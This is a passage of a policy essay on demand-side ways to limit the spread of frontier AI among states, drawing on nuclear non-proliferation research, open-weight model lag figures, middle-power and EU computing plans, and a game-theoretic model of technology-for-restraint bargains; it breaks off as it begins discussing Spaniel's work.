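# Demand-Side Strategies for Limiting the Spread of Frontier AI

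## Supply controls, demand reduction and what it means for AI to spread

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. A government that wants few other countries to join has two broad options. It can use supply controls, such as an export ban on advanced chips, to deny them the means of building such a system. It can also use demand-side measures to try to reduce their wish to build one. These are mostly offers: a share in the resources or proceeds of advanced AI (benefit sharing), terms for using models or computing power that someone else controls (an access arrangement), a promise of defence against attack (a security guarantee), or a promise by a powerful state not to use its power to threaten another's survival (an assurance of restraint).

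The demand-side approach comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where scholars have argued for decades about why so few countries built the bomb. Whether the approach applies to AI depends partly on what AI takes to build and what people mean by the spread of AI.

### What it takes to build frontier AI

Developers train a model by running a learning algorithm on enormous quantities of data, using data centres full of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, while the best chips come from a supply chain with only a few firms. They also stress the difference in costs. In 2024, the computing power for many frontier applications cost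 about $100 million, while a single use of a finished model could cost a few cents.

Each ingredient has its own supply controls, some much stronger than others. Chips are subject to export restrictions, which the United States had extended by 2024 to the machines that make them. A single company, ASML, produces the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Proposals for data centres mostly involve tracking chips. Inspectors could account for chips from the factory to the data centre, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes adding features that let a chip report its location. Talent is harder to control, though Emery-Xu and colleagues list the migration of top researchers as a possible chokepoint. Weights have to be kept secret and protected from theft by hackers and insiders.

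Hendrycks and colleagues direct their controls at terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on the threat that states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects to restrain rival great powers. Demand-side measures are mainly for the large group of countries this leaves out, which are neither pariahs nor superpowers but might decide to build frontier AI for ordinary reasons of national interest.

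### The nuclear precedent

Most people's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the other signatories agreed not to acquire weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear power in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear materials and facilities to check that nobody diverts them to weapons. Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine *Asterisk* that the treaty began weakly, with France, China and several states with active weapons programmes declining to join. Yet it now has 191 signatories, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.

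Kennedy's error can be explained by supply, meaning the difficulty of getting enriched uranium, plutonium and know-how, or by demand, meaning what governments wanted. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, took the supply view to its limit in 1960 when he wrote that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to, though many have since. Scott Sagan's *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011) divides the research the same way, into work on the spread of technical capability and work on the demand for weapons, and finds serious gaps in both. Sagan's earlier *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* challenged the assumption that states want the bomb mainly for military reasons.

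Research on nuclear proliferation has shifted between demand and supply explanations, as the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro describe in a 2017 review, which Chicago Policy Review summarises in *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation*. Early scholars explained proliferation by security threats and predicted far more of it than occurred. Their successors looked at leaders' psychology, domestic elites and international norms. Later statistical studies focused on supply, particularly foreign nuclear assistance, but had trouble separating cause from effect, since help may encourage a weapons programme while states that already want a weapon also seek help. Debs and Monteiro doubt that supply alone can explain much. They argue that if a state still wants a bomb, scarcer materials mainly make it more expensive to build.

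Supply controls still help, because making it harder for a government to develop AI alone makes the alternatives more attractive. Robichaud describes how inspections and the threat of sanctions made it harder and riskier to pursue a nuclear bomb, while military alliances reduced the benefit of having one by giving states security in another way. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot easily buy chips should accept less in return for giving up its own AI programme. The distinction between supply and demand is therefore a way to sort measures that can work together.

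*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals. This modest claim seems right. Nuclear history shows that states able to build a powerful weapon have often chosen not to, and it suggests which conditions helped. It cannot show how likely any state is to forgo frontier AI, because there has been only one nuclear age and we cannot observe how it would have gone without the treaty. Several differences suggest that the spread of AI will be harder to limit. AI has uses across the whole economy, so a state may lose far more by giving up a national programme than by giving up a weapon it hopes never to use. Private firms lead the work, no event like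 Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger, and nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a file of weights that anyone can copy. However, a provider can let a foreign government use a model without handing it over, which is not possible with a warhead.

### Four things people call spread

Demand-side measures are most likely to work when the aim is to limit who can *train* a frontier model. Training takes a very large, sustained commitment of money, chips and people, and when a government is deciding whether to make that commitment, an offer can influence its decision. But a company may train a model for profit whatever its government has promised, so an offer to the state works only if the state is willing to restrain its own industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues see some advantage in dealing with companies, since they are subject to law in a way that states are not.

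A state can also *hold the weights* of a model it could not have trained. It might buy them, steal them or receive them from an ally. A good enough offer could reduce a government's interest in theft. But it would not stop the spread of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because a government needs little motivation to get them that way. Publication also cannot be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards from a published model, copy it and run it on private systems where no one can monitor it.

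In this debate, "spread" should mean an increase in the number of states that can train or hold frontier AI themselves. It should not include remote use of a model on servers that another country's company controls, because the company can monitor the use, refuse requests and cut the customer off. An access arrangement deliberately increases remote use, in the hope that a state with good access will not bother to train its own model. Counting foreign users as proliferation would therefore make such a policy look like a failure when it was working.

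Finally, there is the ability to *do a particular dangerous thing* with any model at all, such as breaking into a power grid or engineering a pathogen. Demand-side measures do little to limit this. Terrorists are not party to bargains between states, and a government that has kept its promise not to train a frontier model can still download a previous-generation model and misuse it.

### The argument in five premises

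The case for demand-side measures, then, is about training and holding. Stated in full, it needs five premises.

1. Something other than its own programme can serve the state's aims. A government that wants protection from a neighbour might accept an ally's promise. One that wants the prestige of a national model will not get it from a subscription.

2. The offer is worth more to the state than the programme. The comparison has to include the programme's cost and its chance of failure, and also whatever the state could get free of charge without accepting any offer.

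3. The state can trust the promise. Bargains of this sort are exposed to a commitment problem: if one side will later gain by breaking its word, and the other side can see that, the deal may fail even though both would have liked it.

4. The provider can tell whether the state is holding back. Otherwise a state can take the offer and build anyway. The IAEA's experience is sobering. Under its basic agreements states themselves declare what inspectors may examine, and in the 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had hidden work from them. AI looks harder in some respects, since chips are not radioactive, although one of the works in Hatz's review, by Baker (2023), argues that checking might become manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware.

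5. The offer does not itself hand over the thing the provider wants to contain. Chips, weights and trained engineers all make attractive gifts, and all of them bring the recipient closer to a programme of its own.

Some offers depend on stricter premises than others. If a security guarantee removed a state's only reason for wanting frontier AI, the provider could manage with fairly poor inspection. A shipment of chips would require better inspection, because the state could use the same chips for training.

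A bargain that satisfied all five would mean fewer states building frontier AI, but it would not necessarily reduce racing, in which states already building it speed up and accept more risk because they fear a rival will get there first. The number of nuclear states stayed low during the Cold War, yet by Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when it ended.

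### Toner's objection: capabilities soon become cheap

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that containment is the right aim. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she criticizes the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues. She points out that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later, she says. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

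She instead proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment.

Recent measurements of open-weight models support Toner's view of how quickly AI capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of leading open-weight models with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for models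 that can run on consumer hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that they match frontier performance within a year, which is quicker than Toner assumed.

In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat larger. In October 2026, Lee and Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In mid-2026, AISI had tested an earlier version of that model and one other model, and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and partly different models, so comparing their figures does not establish a trend. All of these estimates may slightly understate the lag because, as Raschka notes, companies can have stronger systems that they have not released.

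The objection is therefore close to decisive against attempts to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation, because a delay of three to seven months is too short to contain it. The objection does much less damage to the case for discouraging new frontier programmes. A country that downloads Kimi gets a very good model but not the data centres or engineers to train the next one, so it will still depend on foreign companies being willing to publish. Toner accepts something like this. She separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets", says that her argument concerns only the latter, and considers chip export controls a much more realistic tool for limiting how many players can build the largest clusters.

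She also thinks delay is valuable, and there is now an example. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its skill at building cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, with weak safeguards, about five months later. This is Anthropic's account of its own decision. A few months' delay also helps only as much as defenders use it, because finding a flaw does not fix it on every machine. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were already public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

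Anthropic created this delay by holding back its own product. No foreign government had accepted an offer. The episode therefore leaves open whether benefits or promises to other states could produce a delay, though it supports the claim that a short one can be worth having.

The lag also matters for the second premise, because it limits what a provider can offer. If a free model does nearly everything the best one does, access to the best one is worth little, and no government will give up much to get it. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the two, and months are a poor measure of it. Epoch AI's four-month lag was about as wide, in points on its index, as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A cyber command would probably notice that difference, though a tax office might never do so.

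## Why a state would want frontier AI of its own

To talk a government out of building frontier AI, a provider has to know why the government wants it, because an offer that persuades a government motivated by fear may not persuade one motivated by pride.

### Why states wanted the bomb

Sagan compares three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons. The most familiar is security, the idea that a state with a nuclear-armed rival must build its own bomb or find an ally that will retaliate on its behalf. The Soviet Union fits this well. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the men running the Soviet programme that "the balance has been destroyed" and asked for a bomb as soon as possible. On this view, weapons should spread from rival to rival, because each new arsenal threatens another state.

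India fits the security explanation less well. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, and American intelligence thought India could test its own by about 1968. India waited until 1974, without a crash programme or any consistent effort to find a nuclear protector. Sagan describes a long fight inside the government. Prime Minister Shastri thought an arsenal too expensive. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that 50 bombs would cost under $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Bhabha's successor stopped the work, but the commission's scientists revived it after the successor's death. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, nobody asked the armed services how it would affect their war plans, and the defence minister learned of the decision ten days before the test. Gandhi's public support rose by a third in the following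 month. Sagan admits there is no firm evidence of her reasons, but the episode looks more like domestic politics than defence. Laboratories, officers or politicians wanted a programme for their own purposes, and a foreign threat helped them justify it.

Sagan's third explanation is about norms and status. Governments acquire some things, such as national airlines, because they believe a modern state should have them. France began secret nuclear weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956. The usual account is that France built the bomb because it stopped trusting American protection, especially after Suez. West Germany, Italy and several other countries faced the same Soviet threat and had the same reasons to doubt the Americans, but did not build nuclear weapons. De Gaulle told one strategist that the only important question was "Will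 France remain France?" By the 1990s the norm had changed. Ukraine became independent with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and gave them up, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty meant that new nuclear states were grouped with North Korea and Iraq. American money and the prospect of economic penalties also contributed.

The political scientist Etel Solingen explains why nuclear aspirants in East Asia and the Middle East behaved so differently by looking at how their leaders stayed in power. Leaders who depend on trade and growth avoid the bomb because it would damage their economic programme. Those who rely on self-sufficiency, state and military enterprises and nationalism have less to lose, and can use a weapons programme to win support. Sagan applies the same argument to Argentina and Brazil. Civilian governments there, backed by banks and exporters, abandoned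 their nuclear programmes in the years after Argentina lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain, when security concerns alone would have led them to continue.

*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) returns to security as the motive but adds a condition. A state needs the *willingness* to build a bomb, which comes from a serious threat and the lack of a reliable ally. It also needs the *opportunity*, meaning that its own forces or an ally's protection can deter an attack on the programme before it is finished. An ally's protection can therefore shelter a weapons programme, but if that protection is reliable enough, the state has no reason to start one. Chicago Policy Review draws the policy lesson that pressure can stop a weak state, but a strong one can go ahead regardless, so it needs reassurance.

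Sagan accepts that security explains the largest number of cases. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* goes further and argues that domestic politics and norms respond to security concerns. That may be right about nuclear weapons, whose main use is military, but it is a weaker guide to AI, which can also write software and design drugs. Sagan also complains that scholars often start with a decision to build and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. This criticism applies better to AI, since analysts could easily do the same with every government that mentions sovereignty when it announces an AI budget.

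### Using AI, owning it and being first

A government that says it wants advanced AI may want to *use* the best models, in its hospitals or its army. It may want to *own* one, holding the weights and keeping the ability to train a successor, so that no foreigner can take it away. Or it may want to be *first*, with better AI than a rival has. An access arrangement can satisfy a government that wants to use AI, but not one that wants to own it, unless the provider hands over the technology it hoped to contain. No offer can satisfy two rivals that both want to be first.

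The usual slogan, "sovereign AI", blurs several different aims together. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a policy memo drawing on research at Carnegie and Stanford, finds that a growing number of governments want a say in how AI is made, used and regulated on their own territory. But a country doesn't have to build a model to use and regulate it. oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues that being first matters only to the United States and China, whose aims towards each other are a separate problem. It argues that other countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing a frontier model at home. If so, a provider could in principle supply what most states want.

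### Matching offers to motives

A security guarantee or the use of an ally's military systems could reassure a government that fears a neighbour will gain a military lead through AI, but a share of AI profits would not. If the government fears the very state offering the guarantee, the guarantee is useless, and only an assurance of restraint from that state is relevant. Even a government with a real enemy may refuse a guarantee. Indian officials, for example, rejected bilateral nuclear guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment.

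Economic growth is mainly a reason to use AI rather than own it. A factory benefits from a good model no matter who owns it, so access to frontier AI would address much of this motive, while a promise of defence would address none of it. The exception is the profit from selling AI, which goes to its owners. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues that once economies depend on frontier AI, its owners will keep widening their lead while everyone else remains a customer. Access would not change that, but benefit sharing might if it gave other states a claim on the proceeds.

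Solingen's argument may partly reverse for AI. Outward-looking governments gave up nuclear weapons because pursuing them threatened trade, but they have good reason to want AI because it promises growth. They also have the most to lose from being cut off from foreign chips and cloud services. I expect them to import and apply AI, and inward-looking governments to insist on building their own.

The fear of dependence is the hardest motive to satisfy, because a subscription increases dependence. A provider can withdraw access, and in June 2026 the United States briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models. Chips or weights on the customer's own territory would be more reassuring, though riskier for the provider. The other possibility is to make the dependence mutual. The research group Forethought suggests that middle powers help the United States compete with China and demand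 continued access to frontier AI in return. It concedes that this is hard, since it is unclear what a country like Britain could do if Washington later refused. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra 2026) argues that tying European industry to American labs would only lead to further capture.

A government that wants a national model for prestige needs a different kind of offer, because using another country's model would not give it that status, just as renting American warheads would not have made France feel like a great power. It might accept another sign of status instead. Sagan suggested making permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India conditional on their staying non-nuclear. The AI equivalent could be a seat on a body that sets rules for frontier systems. However, Ukraine could gain standing by giving up its nuclear weapons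 because a treaty had already made that respectable, and no such treaty exists for AI.

Finally, a domestic company may want to build a frontier model because it expects to make money. Contracts, customers or a licence to build on a foreign model might affect that motive, but military promises and assurances of restraint would not.

Most governments will have several of these motives, and a policy that addresses one can strengthen another. Sagan found that when the United States guaranteed its allies' security by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, it reassured them but also showed other governments that great powers rely on such weapons. A leading AI state that reassures its allies by advertising what its military can do with AI would run the same risk.

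### What middle powers are doing

The Carnegie study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) finds no common strategy among middle powers. Some governments want national models, and some hope to control a chokepoint in the supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML. Others are concentrating on adoption or betting on new technical directions, and many have made no serious move.

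Much of the advice to middle powers is to give up on full independence. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists options that include specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two superpowers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says the race that middle powers can win is the one to bring frontier AI into their governments and economies.

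In the interview, Leicht also makes the much more ambitious proposal that allied democracies build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some technological independence.

If that is correct, it changes which states need an offer. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, most middle powers may have the willingness to build frontier AI but lack the opportunity, although they lack money and chips, whereas a nuclear aspirant lacked protection from attack. Nobody needs to pay a state to abstain from something it cannot do alone. A coalition is the more plausible new builder, and an offer could stop it by satisfying one or two members whose money or engineers the others could not replace. Being irreplaceable also gives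 those members a strong bargaining position.

### What a national model would be worth

The value of a national model also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium. They call the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More computing power keeps producing big gains, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and the incentive to restrict its best systems. A national model would be worth most in this world, provided it was at the frontier, but a middle power would also find it hardest to build one. Winter-Levy and colleagues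 suggest that some middle powers should instead find a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. An offer of access would be extremely valuable but very hard to believe, since the United States would have so much to gain from withdrawing it.

The label Tiered Access fits the case where the premium is large and progress is slower. A state that is behind then has time to catch up, because the frontier will not have moved far by the time its programme is finished. A long national effort starts to look like a reasonable investment, and a provider would have to promise good access for just as long to compete with it.

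When the premium is small, owning a frontier model matters much less. The name Transform or Die suits a world where progress is still fast. Cheap models almost as good as the best keep arriving, and the danger for a country is that its companies and public services cannot adapt quickly enough. Adopt for Advantage suits slower progress, which gives the country more time to adapt. In either case, a government would probably do better to buy computing power and train people to use AI than to pay for its own frontier model. The provider would have little to offer such a government, but there would also be little spread of frontier models to prevent.

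The premium varies by use, so a country may be in more than one of these situations at once. It may have little interest in owning a frontier model for most purposes but badly want one for a few.

The two variables also leave out cost. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, asks instead whether models will become interchangeable and how much capital it will take to compete. In one of his scenarios, AI resembles crude oil in that every supplier sells much the same thing, but only giant companies can afford to produce it. A state refused by one supplier could then go to another, so it would have much less reason to own a model, even though very few countries had one.

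### Europe's computing centres

The European Union is a good example of what governments want, since it has money and openly wants more independence. Its leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, described plans for seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, costing around €30 billion. She thought Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion.

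The EU is offering €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories and hopes private investors will add €20 billion, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that a fight between member states over the next EU budget is holding up the plan.

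The plan is small for a bid to own a frontier model, and it does not look like a bid to be first. The whole €30 billion is about a fifteenth of what Leicht thinks a joint frontier effort would cost, and it is spread over seven sites. Leaders in Dublin seemed more interested in computing capacity and industry. António Costa, president of the European Council, called for faster adoption and fewer critical dependencies. President Macron wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that a steering note for the meeting did list advanced models among the things Europe gets from overseas, but alongside computing, cloud services, chips and software.

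Guaranteed access to American models would therefore leave much of the European demand unmet. It would not bring customers to Mistral, the French AI company, or address the Commission's worry that foreign cloud providers expose European data and could interrupt service. A reliable supply of chips for data centres in Europe would meet more of that demand. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers, but chips already installed would keep working if a supplier stopped selling more, whereas a company can end access to its model overnight.

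Such centres can train models as well as run them, which creates a problem familiar from nuclear power. In 1996, 57 states had or were building power or research reactors, and by one estimate about thirty had the industry and expertise to build a bomb quickly. Sagan argued that year that the long-term task was to keep these states from wanting one. Seven gigafactories would not make the EU a frontier developer, but a lack of equipment would constrain it less, so its restraint would depend more on whether it wanted frontier AI.

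### When the builder is a company

Satisfying a government may not be enough, because much of frontier AI comes from companies that build it for profit. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models, and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, lies mainly in the frontier labs. Newman (2026) says in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. A government could accept a generous offer and make its promise in good faith while a company in its country raises money for a bigger model. The nuclear case offers little help with this problem, because the laboratories that tried to build a bomb generally worked for the state.

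Governments have power over companies because they can license large training runs, restrict what a developer releases, or decide whom to fund. The American restrictions of June 2026 show that a government can interrupt a leading company's business at short notice, although they concerned the use and release of models, not their training. Outside the United States and China, funding probably gives governments more power than regulation does. If European companies could easily finance frontier-scale computing themselves, the European Commission would not need to offer €10 billion to attract them. A government that had promised restraint could attach conditions to such funding or withhold it.

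It is less certain that the state would want to. The people who know most about a technology often have a stake in building it. Bhabha supplied optimistic figures for the bomb his own agency would make. Stanciuc reports that the two outsiders due to brief the leaders in Dublin were Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about AI. The leaders were therefore not due to hear only from industry, and a briefing does not prove influence. Still, a prime minister who has presented a company as the nation's hope in AI will find it awkward to tell that company to stop.

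So a workable bargain would probably have to include the company. Sagan similarly recommended that the United States offer weapons scientists other research, so that they had less need of a bomb programme. An AI company might accept public contracts, or the right to adapt a foreign frontier model and sell the result, if that paid better than training its own. If the company refused and moved to the United States, the number of states with frontier AI would stay the same, but the race there would have one more competitor.

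## Technology in exchange for restraint: when the bargain holds

Even a government that can restrain its own companies and would accept something in place of a national programme has to trust the state making the offer. That state also has to trust the government to hold back. No court can enforce the bargain, so it will last only if each side expects to lose by breaking it.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used game theory to study when such a bargain holds. In their model, a leader shares its older AI discoveries with a follower, which in return stops pursuing the decisive one. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology. They call the paper preliminary, so their computational results deserve some caution, but recomputing the main example from the model's rules gives the same answer.

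### The rules of the game

Two states each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Further on lies transformative AI, which here means a breakthrough big enough to settle the contest. Neither state knows how far away it is. Every period has the same order of moves:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, which harms both states.
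3. Both states see the results. If a discovery at the frontier turns out to be transformative AI, the contest is over and nobody has any more choices to make.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to give to the other.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| G | the leader's initial lead, in discoveries | 1, 2, 3 or more |
| ν | chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
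| θ | chance that a new discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| φ | chance that a period of research causes a failure | only the product λφ matters |
| λ | cost of each failure to each state | λφ = 0.25 |
| α | total benefit of one basic discovery, per period | 0.9 |
| τ | gain per period to the state that reaches transformative AI first | 1 |
| κ | loss per period to the other state | 4 |
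| δ | value of the next period relative to the present one | 0.95 |

Costs and benefits are measured in units of the cost of one period of research. A state that alone has a discovery gets α from it each period. If both states have it, each gets α/2, so a leader that shares a discovery gives up half its value. These benefits continue forever, as do τ and κ. With δ at 0.95, a benefit of 1 in every future period is worth 19 today.

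Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. But when the leader makes the last discovery and reaches transformative AI, it shares nothing. If the leader fails to share before then, or the follower does any research, the deal ends permanently and both states behave as they would have without it. Game theorists call this kind of punishment a grim trigger.

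Both states can gain from this bargain. The follower learns almost as fast as it would by doing its own research, but doesn't have to pay for that research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. And because the follower uses only designs that the leader has already tried, it causes no failures, so both states suffer fewer.

### One discovery behind, or two, or three

With the values in the table, the follower refuses the deal when it is one discovery behind, both sides accept when the follower is two behind, and the leader refuses when the follower is three or more behind. Stafford and Trager plot these outcomes, and solving the game with their values gives each side's gain or loss, measured in periods of research spending.

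| Gap | Follower's chance of winning an open race | Follower's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | race |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | deal |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | race |

A follower that is one discovery behind would win an open race about a third of the time. With so much at stake, it values that chance more than free technology. The technology becomes more attractive as the follower falls further behind and its chance of winning shrinks.

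Each time the leader makes a discovery, it chooses whether to share an older one. Sharing lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in total, while refusing starts a race. With a lead of two, the leader shares, because the race would lower its payoff by about 9.4: the follower would cause failures and might win. With a lead of three, the race would lower its payoff by only about 8.1, so it refuses to share.

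In this example, a deal is possible only when the gap is two, and even then the margin is thin. Other values allow a deal over a wider range of gaps. The numbers here are not estimates from real countries, so the example doesn't show how wide the range is for any actual pair of states.

If κ, the cost of losing, falls from 4 to 1, the follower has less reason to race and would accept a deal even if it were only one discovery behind. But the leader also has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap, so there is no deal that both would accept.

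The model's most surprising result is that higher stakes can make a bargain possible. Higher stakes make the follower less willing to accept, but a follower that is far enough behind will always accept because its chance of winning is close to zero. The leader is harder to persuade, since it has little reason to offer technology to a follower that far behind. Higher stakes make it willing to do so at larger gaps, and when they are high enough, there is some gap at which both sides agree.

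So in this model the leader offers technology only to followers that worry it, which is another reason to expect that most middle powers acting alone would get no offer.

### When a large lead is enough

A large enough lead can sometimes prevent a race, either because the follower gives up on its own or because both sides will then accept a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it depends on how valuable basic AI is.

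Consider a follower so far behind that it has no chance of reaching transformative AI first. It can still benefit from rediscovering things the leader already knows. One period of research has an expected value of

ν × (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ)

and costs 1 + λφ, the research itself plus the follower's own share of the harm from its failures. In the example, the benefit is 3.42 and the cost is 1.25, so even a hopeless follower keeps going. It would stop only if α were below about 0.33.

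If α is between about 0.33 and 0.5, the distant follower would carry on alone, but the leader will share technology to stop it, however large the lead. The leader does this to avoid the follower's accidents, not because it fears losing, and at these values avoiding them is worth more to it than keeping its discoveries to itself. Above 0.5, this is no longer true, so a leader that is far ahead prefers to accept the accidents. A deal is then possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The example, with α at 0.9, is in this range. If α is higher still, both sides want their own discoveries so much that no gap allows a deal.

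AI research pays off commercially, which suggests a high α. But the model assumes that research costs the same at every level, whereas each generation of frontier models has cost more to train than the last. A country far behind may therefore give up frontier training, even though AI is very valuable to it, and continue with cheaper research that threatens nobody. Stafford and Trager allow for this, noting that a real agreement could permit research in related areas, as the nuclear treaty permits work on reactors.

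The Goldilocks effect also implies that export controls may prevent a deal. By slowing the follower, they may widen the gap until the leader sees no reason to offer anything. If basic AI is valuable enough, the follower will keep doing research anyway, and the race will continue at a slower pace.

### Technology or money

A single large payment for restraint fails because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments are more promising, and Stafford and Trager solve a version of the model in which the leader transfers wealth instead of knowledge.

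The follower then learns nothing while the leader keeps advancing, so the gap grows. Suppose a follower ten discoveries behind would give up on its own. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower expects this, so at nine it will resume the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too, and will stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, back to the first payment, so the two never make a deal.

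Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The follower is as dangerous in the hundredth period as in the first, so the leader always has the same reason to keep its word. This is an answer to the commitment problem, but an uncomfortable one for anyone who wants to limit the spread of AI, because the leader's promise is believable only because the follower stays capable of racing. A paid follower becomes less of a threat over time, which Stafford and Trager acknowledge is an advantage of paying.

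Payments don't always unravel. If discoveries are rare, a follower may expect many more payments even when the leader is one step from cutting it off, so it has no reason to rush. In other cases, only payments work. One likely reason is that a leader can adjust a payment more finely than a whole discovery. At a gap of three in the example, the follower gains 5.8 from the technology deal and the leader loses 0.5, so a deal that gave the follower slightly less might have suited both.

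When basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, sharing technology secures a follower's restraint where money fails, because the follower can expect many years of shared discoveries. If transformative AI is close, the follower can expect little from either technology or money.

Remote access to a model looks more like money than technology, because the customer gets the benefit of the model without learning how to build one. The customer therefore falls further behind as the provider advances.

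### Spaniel's bargain over the bomb

Deals of this kind can work, according to a mathematical analysis by the political scientist William Spaniel. He recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he began the paper in 2009 expecting to show why power politics would doom them, after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme.

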